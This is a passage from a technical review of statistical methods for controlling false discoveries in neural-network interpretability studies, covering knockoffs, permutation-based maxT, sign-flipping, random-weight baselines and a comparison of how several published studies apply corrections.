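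According to Enkhbayar, researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the guarantee covers only the average false share over repeated studies. If the copies were valid and all the large negative statistics came from null features, the number of false discoveries would behave roughly like the number of heads before the twelfth tail in a series of fair coin flips. It would average 12, or 9% of the list, but the false share would exceed 10% about 42% of the time and 15% about 7% of the time.

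The paper also concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry sentiment information and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The first figure is a reasonable estimate if the copies are valid, but the second does not follow. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is small, because its copy is too similar to it, or because another feature carries the same information. The signs of the statistics are also weak evidence against the second claim. Of the 372 statistics with absolute value below 0.158, 203 are positive and 169 are zero or negative. If all these features were null, 203 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the 186 positives expected from coin flips.

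As further support, Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.40 times the average size of W among the others, well above the range of 2 to 3 that the paper calls meaningful. But the method chose these features because their W was large, so some separation is guaranteed. If all 512 statistics were random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, the 129 largest would still average about twice the average size of the rest. The paper's other measure of separation, Cohen's d, divides the difference between the group averages by a typical standard deviation within the groups. It is 1.79 for the real features but would be about 2.7 for the random draws, so neither measure helps to show that the discoveries are true.

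A negative W means that the lasso gave the knockoff copy a larger coefficient than the original feature on this draw. A new set of random copies could reverse the sign. In theory, about half of the null features with a nonzero W should have a negative one, and knockoff+ depends on this to estimate its errors. This is a simpler explanation of the strongly negative values than Enkhbayar's, which is that these features are misleading patterns that correlate with sentiment only in this dataset.

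The regression's 77.4% accuracy is also weak evidence about the selection, because it was measured on the sentences used to fit the regression. The paper reports this accuracy in one place for a model with all features and their knockoff copies, and in another for a model with only the selected features.

It would be easier to judge the study if the paper also reported the spacing and the stability of the list of selected features. The paper gives the rule for the spacing, twice the smallest eigenvalue up to a maximum of 0.95, but not the resulting value. Because 0.002 is added to the diagonal, the spacing is at least 0.004, so the correlation between a feature with variance 1 and its copy could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.996. All results come from one random seed, 2025, so they don't show how many of the 129 features would be selected again with a second set of copies.

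Even with valid copies, the result would not show that the features affect the model's output, because the label is a person's judgement of the review. Enkhbayar acknowledges this limitation but elsewhere in the paper calls the selected features genuine computational patterns.

### Gaussian copies of sparse features

The largest doubt about the study is whether the copies satisfy the exchange condition. Enkhbayar states that the method doesn't assume normality, but a Gaussian copy is exact only if the features are jointly normal. The feature with the third-highest W is active on 5.2% of inputs and zero on the rest. Its Gaussian copy is almost never zero, so the two columns are easy to tell apart. Gaussian copies match the means and covariances of such features (a second-order approximation) but not their zeros.

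*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested this approximation on simulated features. In each row, a random 30 of 100 features shared one normally distributed value and the other 70 were zero. Any two features had a correlation of only 0.29 but were highly dependent. With 200 rows and a target of 0.1, the second-order copies failed to control the FDR. They also failed for features with very heavy tails.

Other non-normal data caused little or no loss of FDR control. In the same paper, second-order copies controlled the FDR for simulated genetic variants that take the values 0, 1 and 2. For 150 real HIV mutations, each coded as present or absent, the FDR was slightly too high in random subsets of 200 or 300 viruses and appeared to be under control with all 1,431. Chu, Gu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* that the approximation has little effect on the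 FDR when the importance measure depends only on averages and covariances. A lasso logistic regression does not strictly meet that condition.

Like the data in the failing simulation, SAE activations contain many zeros. But the 512 SAE features do not all share one value when they are active, and there are 4,096 rows compared with the simulation's 200. The actual FDR of Enkhbayar's list could be close to 0.1 or well above it.

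### How much a wrong feature model can cost

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how far errors in the feature model can raise the FDR. Let Pⱼ be the true distribution of feature j given the other features, and Qⱼ the one the researcher used to make the copies. For each feature, they define

KLⱼ = Σᵢ log [ Pⱼ(Xᵢⱼ) · Qⱼ(X̃ᵢⱼ) / ( Qⱼ(Xᵢⱼ) · Pⱼ(X̃ᵢⱼ) ) ],

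where i runs over the prompts and each distribution is conditional on the other features' activations on prompt i. KLⱼ measures how strongly the data reveal which column is real and which is the copy. It is 0 if the model is exact. For knockoff+ at level α and any ε ≥ 0,

FDR ≤ α · e^ε + P(some null feature has KLⱼ > ε).

If no null feature's KLⱼ ever exceeded 0.2, the FDR at a target of 0.1 would be at most 0.122. Barber and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. If KLⱼ is at least 0.2 with probability close to 1 for some feature, some selection method has an FDR of exactly 0.1 when the model is right and about 0.118 when it is wrong.

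KLⱼ adds up one term per prompt, so the same modelling error weakens the bound more in a larger study. If each term is at most δ, then with 4,096 prompts and 512 features, δ would have to be about 0.0012 to keep the proved bound at 0.15. For normally distributed features with an estimated covariance matrix, the bound is useful only if the researcher estimates the matrix from far more than n · k · (log p)² unlabelled prompts. Here n is the number of labelled prompts, p is the number of features, and k is the largest number of nonzero entries in any column of the inverse covariance matrix. In a study of Enkhbayar's size, this means far more than 160,000 · k prompts, and a factor that affects all features makes k close to 512.

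The theorem does not cover Enkhbayar's study because the theorem requires a feature model that does not depend on the study's own data and assumes that Pⱼ and Qⱼ allow the same set of values. Under a normal distribution, an exact zero has probability zero, so KLⱼ would be infinite for a sparse feature and the bound would be uninformative.

These bounds are also pessimistic because they allow for importance statistics designed to exploit flaws in the copies. A lasso selects features that predict the label, and most differences between a feature and its copy don't affect that selection. Candès and colleagues simulated 800 rows of 1,500 normally distributed features and made copies using increasingly wrong covariance matrices. Power and FDR were almost the same with an error of nearly 50% as with the true matrix. When the error was nearly 100%, the FDR was still below its target and power was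 only slightly lower.

The errors in that simulation came from overfitting the covariance to the study's own data, and Enkhbayar's estimate may be overfitted too. *Deep Knockoffs* notes that overfitted copies usually make the method more conservative, though nobody had explained why. This is some reassurance about the estimated covariance, but not about the zeros.

### Better copies, and a test of the copies

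Language models suit the model-X approach in one respect, because even when labels are scarce, a researcher can record activations on as much unlabelled text as they like and use them to build a better feature model. *Deep Knockoffs* trains a neural network to generate copies, with a loss that penalises any detectable difference between the original data and the data after a swap. In the simulation with many zeros, its copies were imperfect but still controlled the FDR. That network handled 100 features and trained on 10,000 rows, so 512 SAE features would be a larger problem. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) instead models the features as a mixture of normal distributions and reports that the procedure is robust to moderate errors in that model. An ordinary normal mixture never produces exact zeros, so SAE features would need a model that first determines whether each feature is active.

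Errors in the copies may matter less if the importance statistic accurately models how the label depends on the features. *ARK* (2023) describes a result that such a statistic can compensate for errors in the model of the feature distribution.

Researchers can also measure the error rate directly, using a check described in *Deep Knockoffs*. They keep the real activations but replace the labels with simulated ones that depend on a few chosen features through a known formula. They then run the whole procedure and calculate the fraction of reported features that are not among the chosen ones. Averaging this fraction over many repetitions gives an estimate of the FDR for these activations and these knockoff copies. For Enkhbayar's study, the check would require only new labels and repeated regressions on existing data. The estimate would depend on the formula for the labels, so a careful check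 would try several.

### Groups of correlated features

When a researcher cannot distinguish between near-duplicate features from the data, they can test whether the group as a whole carries information about the label. Chu and colleagues define the null hypothesis for a group as the label being independent of all the group's features, given the features in every other group. The copies then only need to satisfy the exchange condition for swaps of whole groups. In the Gaussian formula, D can therefore have nonzero off-diagonal entries between features of the same group.

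If A and B are tested separately, each one's copy has a correlation of 0.99 with the original. If they are tested as a group, and that group is uncorrelated with all other features, their copies can be completely independent of the originals, because D can equal the pair's covariance matrix. Group testing also works when B is an exact duplicate of A. Both individual nulls are then true, but the group null is false if the label depends on A.

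A group discovery does not show which member matters, and the FDR becomes the expected share of selected groups that are false. If a researcher reports every member of each selected group as a separate discovery, the guarantee no longer applies. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) recommends group knockoffs to address the same loss of power in genetic studies. For SAE features, the groups could come from correlations between activations on unlabelled text, which would put many split features together. The researcher has to choose the groups without using the test labels.

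### Averaging over several sets of copies

Knockoff copies are random, so two runs on the same data can select different features. Candès and colleagues ran knockoffs ten times on the Crohn's disease data and found 18 clusters per run on average. Of the 38 different clusters found across the runs, five appeared in all ten and 11 appeared in only one.

Reporting the features that appear in most runs does not by itself guarantee FDR control. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, solved this with e-values. They showed that knockoff+ gives the same list as the e-BH procedure if each selected feature has the e-value

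eⱼ = p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)

and every other feature has 0. In Enkhbayar's study, the 129 selected features would each have an e-value of 512/12, or 42.7. For a list of 129 at α = 0.1, e-BH requires 512/(0.1 · 129), or 39.7.

These numbers are not all strict e-values, because the number for a single null feature can have an expected value above 1. But the expected values for all null features sum to at most p, which is enough for the e-BH proof. This bound still holds after averaging, so the researcher can generate many sets of copies, average each feature's numbers over the runs, and apply e-BH to the averages while keeping the FDR at most α.

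The individual runs should use a stricter level than the final step. Suppose each run uses 0.05 and selects 100 of 512 features, with four statistics at or below −t. Each selected feature then gets an e-value of 512/5, or 102.4, from that run. At a final level of 0.1, selecting 100 features requires each to have an average e-value of at least 51.2 across runs. A feature therefore qualifies if at least half of the runs select it, provided at least 99 others also qualify. If both levels were 0.1, most features would have to be selected in nearly every run.

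Averaging over sets of knockoff copies removes the dependence on a single random draw, but it cannot correct a wrong feature model, because every set has the same flaw. The results also still depend on which prompts the study used.

### Testing one feature at a time

Knockoff+ cannot report fewer than ten features at α = 0.1, so it is unsuitable for a behaviour that depends on only a few. For such cases, Candès and colleagues propose the *conditional randomization test*. The researcher repeatedly replaces one feature's activations with random draws from its distribution given the other features, recomputes its importance each time, and obtains a p-value by ranking the original importance among the recomputed values. This method tests the same conditional null and requires the same knowledge of the feature distribution, so Gaussian draws would again be wrong for sparse features.

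The p-values can depend on one another in complicated ways, so BH is not guaranteed in general to control the error rate, but Bonferroni and BY are. In a simulation with 600 features, the test found more true features than knockoffs did, but it took about three years of computing time on a single processor, while knockoffs took six hours. Testing only a few dozen features that the researcher chose using separate data would take far less computing time.

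## Permutation, sign-flipping and randomised networks as null models

Knockoffs and the conditional randomization test need a model of the features' joint distribution. Researchers testing the marginal null, that a feature on its own is unrelated to the label, can shuffle the labels instead. They keep the activations fixed, randomly reassign the labels to the prompts, and recompute every test statistic. Repeating this many times shows how the statistics would vary if no feature were related to the label.

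### Why shuffled labels preserve the correlations

Each row of the table still holds the activations of all features on one prompt, so the shuffles leave the relations between features intact. With standardised activations and labels, the statistic of feature j under a shuffle π is

Zⱼ* = (1/√n) · Σᵢ XᵢⱼY_π(i).

Over all n! orderings of the labels, the correlation between Zⱼ* and Zₖ* exactly equals the sample correlation between the two features' activations. The real statistics of two null features have the same correlation, as shown earlier, so the researcher does not need to estimate a correlation matrix. Features A and B have a correlation of 0.995, so nearly every shuffle that gives A a large statistic also gives B one. Shuffling the labels separately for each feature would still give each statistic the right distribution, but it would remove the correlations between them.

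### The maxT procedure

Westfall and Young's maxT procedure, from 1993, uses the shuffles to control the FWER, the probability of any false report. It works as follows.

1. Compute every component's test statistic with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels w − 1 times and recompute all the statistics each time. With the real labels, this gives w sets of statistics.
3. Record the largest statistic in each set.
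4. Find the smallest value q for which at least a share 1 − α of these maxima are at or below q.
5. Reject every component whose real statistic is above q.
6. Remove the rejected components, recompute the maxima from the remaining ones, and repeat from step 4 until nothing new passes.

The single-step version stops after step 5, and the step-down version includes step 6. An exercise in *Multiple testing* has three components, five sets and α = 0.2:

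| | Real labels | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 | Shuffle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Component 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Component 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Largest of the three | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Largest without component 2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Four of the five maxima are at most 6.2, so the first cut-off is 6.2 and only component 2 passes. Without component 2, the cut-off falls to 6.0 and component 1 passes too. The cut-off then falls to 4.4, and component 3 fails.

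The w sets of labels must include the real ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes this point about an earlier method that left them out. Without the real labels, a p-value could be exactly zero, which has probability zero for a valid p-value under the null hypothesis. With them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/w, so maxT cannot reject any hypothesis if w is below 1/α.

MaxT controls the FWER as long as shuffling the labels does not change the joint distribution of the true nulls' statistics. Under that condition, the largest real statistic among the true nulls is one of w exchangeable maxima, so with probability at least 1 − α it is at or below the cut-off that the true nulls alone would give. MaxT's actual cut-off is at least as high, because it takes maxima over more components, so in that event it rejects no true null in the first round. All the true nulls are then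 still in the table for the next round, where the same argument applies.

### Subset pivotality

The usual condition for FWER control when some effects are real is *subset pivotality*. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, define this to mean that the p-values for any set of true nulls have the same joint distribution as they would if all the null hypotheses were true. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It holds in their examples because each p-value depends only on the label and one component's data. It can fail if the statistic is a coefficient from a regression on all features at once, since a real effect of one feature can then change the coefficient of another.

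Their examples also assume that the label has no influence on the null components as a group, which the marginal nulls alone do not guarantee. In the earlier example of two coins, each coin is independent of the label but together they determine it, so shuffling the labels changes the joint distribution of the coins and the label.

In large samples, whether shuffling the labels gives maxT the right cut-off depends only on the correlations between the test statistics. For two features unrelated to the label, the real statistics have correlation E[Y²XⱼXₖ] and the shuffled ones have correlation E[XⱼXₖ]. These are equal when half of the prompts have the label +1 and half −1, because Y² is then always 1. They can differ a lot when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose 10% of prompts are positive, and 100 null features have pairwise correlations of 0.9 on negative prompts and 0 on positive ones. The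 real statistics then have correlations of 0.09, but the shuffled ones have correlations of 0.81. As a result, maxT sets its cut-off too low, and with one-sided tests at the 5% level it makes at least one false report in about 31% of studies.

### The gain over Bonferroni

When components are strongly correlated, their largest null statistic tends to be smaller, so maxT can use a lower cut-off. The table gives approximate one-sided cut-offs at α = 0.05 for 144 heads whose null statistics are normal and equally correlated.

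| Method | Correlation | Cut-off for the statistic | Corresponding p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any | 3.39 | 0.00035 |
| maxT | 0 | 3.38 | 0.00036 |
| maxT | 0.5 | 3.13 | 0.0009 |
| maxT | 0.9 | 2.41 | 0.008 |
| maxT | 1 | 1.64 | 0.05 |

A head whose statistic averages 3 would pass Bonferroni in about 35% of studies. With correlations of 0.9, it would pass maxT in about 72%. MaxT needs no assumption about the signs of the correlations, so a mixture of supporting and opposing heads does not make it invalid.

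*Multiple testing* compares the methods on measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 bacterial samples, testing each gene for an association with vitamin production. At α = 0.05, Bonferroni and Holm each rejected 53 hypotheses and maxT rejected 74.

Meinshausen and colleagues also showed that this gain is close to the best possible in some settings. If the tests form B independent blocks and are perfectly dependent within each block, the ideal p-value cut-off is about α/B instead of α/m. For 144 heads in 12 such blocks, it is 0.0043, about 12 times the Bonferroni cut-off. They proved that, as the number of tests grows, no single-cut-off procedure that controls the FWER can do noticeably better than maxT, provided that the blocks are independent and not too large and that real effects are few compared with the number of blocks. A factor shared by all heads, such as prompt difficulty, makes the blocks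 dependent. MaxT is still valid then, but the optimality result no longer applies.

### Flipping the signs of ablation effects

An ablation study has no labels to shuffle. Its data are the effects Dᵢⱼ of removing head j on prompt i, and under the interventional null the average effect of head j is zero. The researcher can instead multiply each prompt's whole row of effects by +1 or −1 at random, recompute every head's statistic, and run maxT on the results. All heads' effects on a prompt flip together, so two effects with the same sign on a prompt still have the same sign after the flip, which preserves the correlation between heads. The procedure reuses the measured effects, so it requires no further runs of the model.

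The sign-flipping test for a single hypothesis goes back to Fisher in 1935. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) explains that the test does not require normal data or equal variances, but does require each observation to be distributed symmetrically about its mean under the null hypothesis. MaxT requires joint symmetry, meaning that the row of effects of all null heads must have the same distribution when every sign is reversed.

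Ablation effects can easily be asymmetric. Suppose removing a head lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.9 on 10% of prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the others. The average effect is zero, so the null is true. A researcher uses a one-sided sign-flipping test on 20 independent prompts to check whether removing the head raises the log-probability. There is a 12% chance that it does so on all 20 prompts, which gives a p-value of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With 100 prompts, this head passes the Bonferroni cut-off for 144 tests in about 0.8% of studies, when it should pass in at most 0.035%.

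The problem shrinks as samples grow. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the false-positive rate approaches its nominal level even for very skewed data. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves a similar result for flipping whole groups of observations, as long as no single group dominates. Both results concern one test at a fixed level, so they are less reassuring for the far tail, where corrections for many tests set their thresholds.

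### Shared templates and confounded labels

Shuffling labels or flipping signs prompt by prompt gives wrong answers if the prompts are not independent sampling units. Suppose 100 prompts come from ten templates, all prompts from a template have the same label, and a null feature's activations have a correlation of 0.1 within templates. Shuffling the 100 labels individually mixes positive and negative labels within each template, which never happens in the real data. The real statistic has 1.9 times the variance of the shuffled ones, and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 15.5% of the time.

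The remedy is to shuffle labels across whole templates, so that all prompts from a template get the same label. If the label varies within templates, researchers can shuffle it separately within each one. For ablation effects, all prompts from a template get the same random sign. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* assigns signs this way to its groups of related prompts, drawing 10,000 random sign patterns for each test.

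With few blocks, there are few distinct rearrangements. Ten templates, half of them positive, allow only 252 assignments of labels. For sign flips, reversing every sign leaves a two-sided statistic unchanged, so the p-value with F blocks is at least 2/2^F. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) uses eight blocks, so it cannot obtain a p-value below 2/256. A study needs at least 13 templates to pass a Bonferroni correction across 144 heads.

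MaxT at α = 0.05 needs only six templates, because it compares each head's statistic with one maximum per sign pattern and doesn't use a stricter cut-off for each head. But rejection is unlikely, though possible, with six templates, which allow only 64 sign patterns. A head's real statistic would have to exceed the largest statistic of all 144 heads under each of the 62 patterns other than the real one and its reverse.

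Labels can also be confounded with other properties of the prompts. If positive reviews in a dataset tend to be longer than negative ones, a feature that responds only to length has a real association with the label. Its marginal null is false, so rejecting it with maxT is correct, but the researcher wanted features related to sentiment. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length and topic tests a more suitable null, that the feature is unrelated to the label within such groups. Guo and colleagues' division of prompts by task, answer and length could provide these groups.

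When groups would be too small, *Multiple testing* describes an alternative, the Freedman–Lane method:

1. Regress each feature's activation on length and the other nuisance variables, leaving out the label.
2. Permute the residuals, using the same permutation for every feature.
3. Add the permuted residuals to the fitted values to get new activations.
4. Recompute the statistic for the label in a regression that includes the nuisance variables, and repeat from step 2.

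The results can be used directly in maxT. The method is only approximately valid, and it removes only the part of the confounding that the regression captures. A feature that responds to very long reviews but not to moderately long ones could still pass if the regression includes only a linear term for length.

### Benjamini–Hochberg on permutation p-values

A researcher can also use the shuffles to compute one p-value for each component and then apply BH. Permutation makes each p-value valid without a normal approximation. But BH uses only the list of p-values, whereas maxT takes its cut-off from the joint distribution of the statistics, so BH's FDR guarantee still needs independence or PRDS. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) states its theorems for BH under these conditions and remarks that in practice researchers usually assume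 PRDS unless they have explicit evidence against it.

The p-values also have limited resolution. With B random shuffles, the p-value of a component is

(1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1),

so, as with conformal p-values, BH can report k of m components only if B + 1 is at least m/(kα). For the 32,768 features of the SAE that Enkhbayar used, about 655,000 shuffles are necessary before a single feature can pass BH at α = 0.05. Reporting ten features takes about 65,500 shuffles, and reporting 100 takes about 6,550. A study with 1,000 shuffles could report a feature only if at least 655 features passed together. An empty list from such a study would say little about the features. These are minimum numbers, and *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends 100 shuffles per hypothesis tested, or about 3.3 million for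 this SAE. MaxT can reject a single feature with 1,000 shuffles, or even with 20 sets at α = 0.05, however many features the study tests.

Computing 655,360 statistics for each of 32,768 features requires about 21 billion in total. Adaptive methods reduce this number by stopping early for features that clearly will not pass. *A constructive approach to selective risk control* (2024) gives a version of BH whose total number of shuffles grows only as m · (log m)².

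Fischer and colleagues also stop early for strong features. In their simplest method, the researcher chooses a number h and counts "losses", the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. After t shuffles with L losses, the p-value is h/(t + h − L), and sampling stops no later than the h-th loss. This is the p-value the feature would have if all remaining shuffles were losses, so it is valid whenever the researcher stops. Suppose h = 10, α = 0.1 and a tenth of the features have no losses. BH can then reject those features after 990 shuffles each, whether the study tests a thousand features or a million. But if only one feature in 32,768 has a real association, that feature still needs the full number of shuffles.

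Stopping the shuffling early can itself create dependence between p-values. Fischer and colleagues prove that the simplest stopping method preserves PRDS when the researcher draws separate shuffles for each hypothesis. For their more efficient methods under PRDS, they rely on heuristic arguments and simulations.

### Permutation bounds on the false discovery proportion

Shuffles can also bound the FDP in a particular study, which FDR control does not do. Hemerik and Goeman proposed a simple bound for a cut-off chosen in advance. The researcher counts how many components pass the cut-off under each of the w sets of labels, one of which is the real set, and takes the 95th percentile of these counts. With probability at least 95%, the number of false reports in the real data is no larger than this percentile.

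The proof resembles the one for maxT. Among the true nulls alone, the real count is one of w exchangeable counts, so it is at or below their 95th percentile with probability at least 95%. Including the other components can only raise the counts.

The bound accounts for correlation automatically. With 100 heads and an uncorrected two-sided test at the 5% level, the average flipped count is five whether the heads' statistics are independent or have the earlier weights of 0.6 and −0.6 on a shared factor. The 95th percentile of the counts would be about 9 in the independent case and about 17 in the correlated one. If 40 heads pass in the real data and the flipped counts give a bound of 17, the researcher can state with 95% confidence that at least 23 of the 40 have real effects.

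This bound is not valid if the researcher tries several cut-offs and keeps the most favourable one. Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2018), in *Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion*, extended it to many cut-offs. Before seeing the data, the researcher fixes a family of candidate curves, ordered from low to high, each giving a bound on the count at every cut-off. The method selects the lowest curve that lies above the counts at every cut-off in at least 95% of the shuffles. The bounds then hold at all cut-offs simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so the researcher can choose a cut-off after looking at the results. Single-step maxT is the special case in which each candidate curve is 0 up to some cut-off and m beyond it.

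A newer method lets the shape of the bound depend on the data. Hemerik (2025), in *Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control*, starts from the same table of shuffled statistics as maxT and a largest acceptable false share γ. For each shuffle, it finds the highest cut-off at which

(number of components passing under the shuffle)/(number passing with the real labels) > γ.

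The final cut-off q is the 95th percentile of these values. With probability at least 95%, the FDP is at most γ at q and at every stricter cut-off. If 42 components pass with γ = 0.05, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at most two of them are false positives, at most one of the top 39 is, and none of the top 19 are. The 95% confidence applies to all three statements jointly.

If fewer than 1/γ components pass, the method rejects the same ones as maxT. For γ = 0.05 this means fewer than 20, so the method has no advantage over maxT in a search for a small circuit. When many effects are real, allowing some errors can produce many more rejections. On the bacterial data, maxT rejected 74 hypotheses, while the older Romano–Wolf method, which bounds the FDP at a single cut-off, rejected 201 with γ = 0.1. With 95% confidence, at least 181 of those are true discoveries.

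These more flexible methods need a stronger assumption than maxT does for an exact guarantee. Shuffling must leave the joint distribution of the null components' statistics unchanged, even given the statistics of the components with real effects. This holds if the data for the null components are independent of the data for the components with real effects, which is unlikely for heads that share a residual stream and prompts. Hemerik shows that the assumption is unnecessary in large samples and found no simulation in which the method failed without it.

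### Networks with random weights

Shuffling labels tests whether activations are related to the labels, but not whether that relation depends on what the network learned, because even an untrained network's activations carry information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) proposes comparing a trained network with copies of it that have random weights.

The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, a standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs. Méloux and co-authors' version of this study produced the false correlations with film-review sentiment mentioned earlier. They gave random weights to BERT, a transformer, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each of the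 300 sentences. They then correlated sentiment with each layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

Bonferroni or BH should remove weak individual correlations that come from testing many layers and components, but not the result of a probe that is far more accurate than chance. A probe can be that accurate even on a random network, because the network still turns different words into different activations, and the probe can learn that sentences containing "terrible" are usually negative. The marginal null is then false, so neither maxT nor label shuffling would remove the finding. However, the finding would not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

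Their test computes a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy, on the trained network and on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks with T at least as large as the trained network's)/(B + 1).

They applied it to three probing tasks with B = 100:

| Task | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | every layer is better, by a wide margin | no layer differs significantly |
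| Part of speech of words in 500 sentences | BERT | better, with the highest accuracy in the middle layers | only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | better, even from the token embeddings alone | the final layers are better |

In the third task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings and only their later weights were randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. The increase over the random networks is therefore a better measure of what the trained layers contribute than the comparison with guessing.

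A layer may encode the information even when its result is not significant. The sentiment probes worked well on trained BERT, and their advantage over probes on random networks grew in the later layers but did not reach significance. The paper makes the same point about part-of-speech information, much of which a probe can already read from the token embeddings.

The paper also states that no dead-salmon findings can remain when the test randomises all weights. This is slightly too strong, because a network with random weights still passes a 5% test up to 5% of the time, and testing several layers raises the chance that at least one passes. For BERT's 12 layers, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Using the largest statistic across each network's layers, as in maxT, would need only 19, because every random network reproduces the dependence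 between its own layers. MaxT would control the FWER if the whole network were no different from a random one. If some layers have learned something, subset pivotality is doubtful, since each layer's activations depend on the weights of all earlier layers.

The method is harder to apply to single components. Head 5 of a random network does not correspond to head 5 of the trained one, and a new SAE trained on random activations has different features. A random network also cannot do the task, so ablating one of its heads will usually change the probability of the correct answer very little. Nearly any head of a trained network that affects the output could exceed that baseline, including heads with no specific role in the behaviour under study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists less drastic alternatives, such as re-randomising a single block, rotating the activations at random,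 or using a partly trained version of the network. Each tests a different null hypothesis, so a study has to report which one it used.

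## Whether interpretability studies meet the assumptions

Bonferroni needs valid p-values, and BH also needs independence or positive dependence. Neither corrects for selecting and testing components on the same prompts. Published interpretability studies differ in which of these conditions they need and in how well they show that those conditions hold.

The eight studies in the tables below are not a random sample. Four formally test circuits, features or connections and are useful as detailed cases. The other four came from a search for papers that apply BH to attention heads. Both selection methods favour papers that report corrections, so the tables cannot show how common corrections are.

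Three of the studies correct for multiple testing across individual parts of a network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested the edges of published circuits, where an edge carries one component's output to another. Guo and colleagues tested SAE features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) tested the signals that attention heads receive from earlier components.

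Four studies correct across other sets of tests. Makou and colleagues compare whole circuits extracted from prompts made of rarer or more common words. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies BH to 18 pairings of a model with a method of intervening on a circuit for sycophancy and lying. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies BH to 95 p-values from across its study of transformers trained on gene activity. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a score for reasoning that a model does not write out, so its tests do not concern components. The eighth study, by Huang, ablates all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and uses no correction.

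| Study | What each test concerns | Null hypothesis | Sampling unit | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (minimality test) | one edge of a circuit | removing the edge matters more than removing 90% of random added edges | random edge, with prompts fixed | one |
| Guo and colleagues | one SAE feature in one task | the feature's importance score is zero | prompt | one |
| Franco and colleagues | one signal | a description of the signal fits its top texts no better than random texts | short text | one |
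| Huang | five selected heads as a group | their effect is like that of five random heads | random set of heads, with prompts fixed | one |
| Makou and colleagues | a comparison of circuits | typically, no difference between word-frequency bands | extracted circuit | – |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | one method in one model | the intervention has no effect | pair of runs | two |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* | one of 95 results | several | several | – |
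| *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* | one model and dataset | the average score is zero | question | two |

A dash marks a study that pools tests of several kinds.

| Study | Correction | Condition it needs | Support given with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Bonferroni across a circuit's edges | valid p-values | binomial test, valid for the prompts used |
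| Guo and colleagues | BH within each task | valid p-values and PRDS or independence | adjusted standard errors, nothing on dependence |
| Franco and colleagues | FDR of 5% within each layer, procedure not named | the same, if the procedure is BH | none |
| Huang | none | selection and testing on independent prompts | separate halves of the data |
| Makou and colleagues | BH | valid p-values and PRDS or independence | a warning about clustering for some exploratory tests |
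| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | BH across 18 tests | the same | none |
| *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* | BH across 95 tests | the same | none |
| *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* | Holm and BH within families | valid p-values for Holm | states that the unit is the question |

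None of the studies that use BH argues, in describing the correction, that its tests satisfy PRDS. Enkhbayar's knockoffs and Khera's e-values do not need PRDS because they allow for dependence.

A reader can sometimes use published p-values to check whether dependence matters. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports BH-adjusted p-values, the lowest levels at which BH would reject each hypothesis. Multiplying them by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/18, or about 3.5, gives the BY-adjusted values, which are valid under any dependence. Of the 14 results below 0.05, 12 stay below it. The other two come from activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Their adjusted p-values rise from 0.023 to 0.080 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.017 to 0.059 for Llama-3.1-70B.

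### Bonferroni across the edges of a circuit

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. They took two from small transformers whose correct circuit is known because a compiler wrote it into the weights. The other four are circuits that researchers found in trained models. Each circuit faced three tests:

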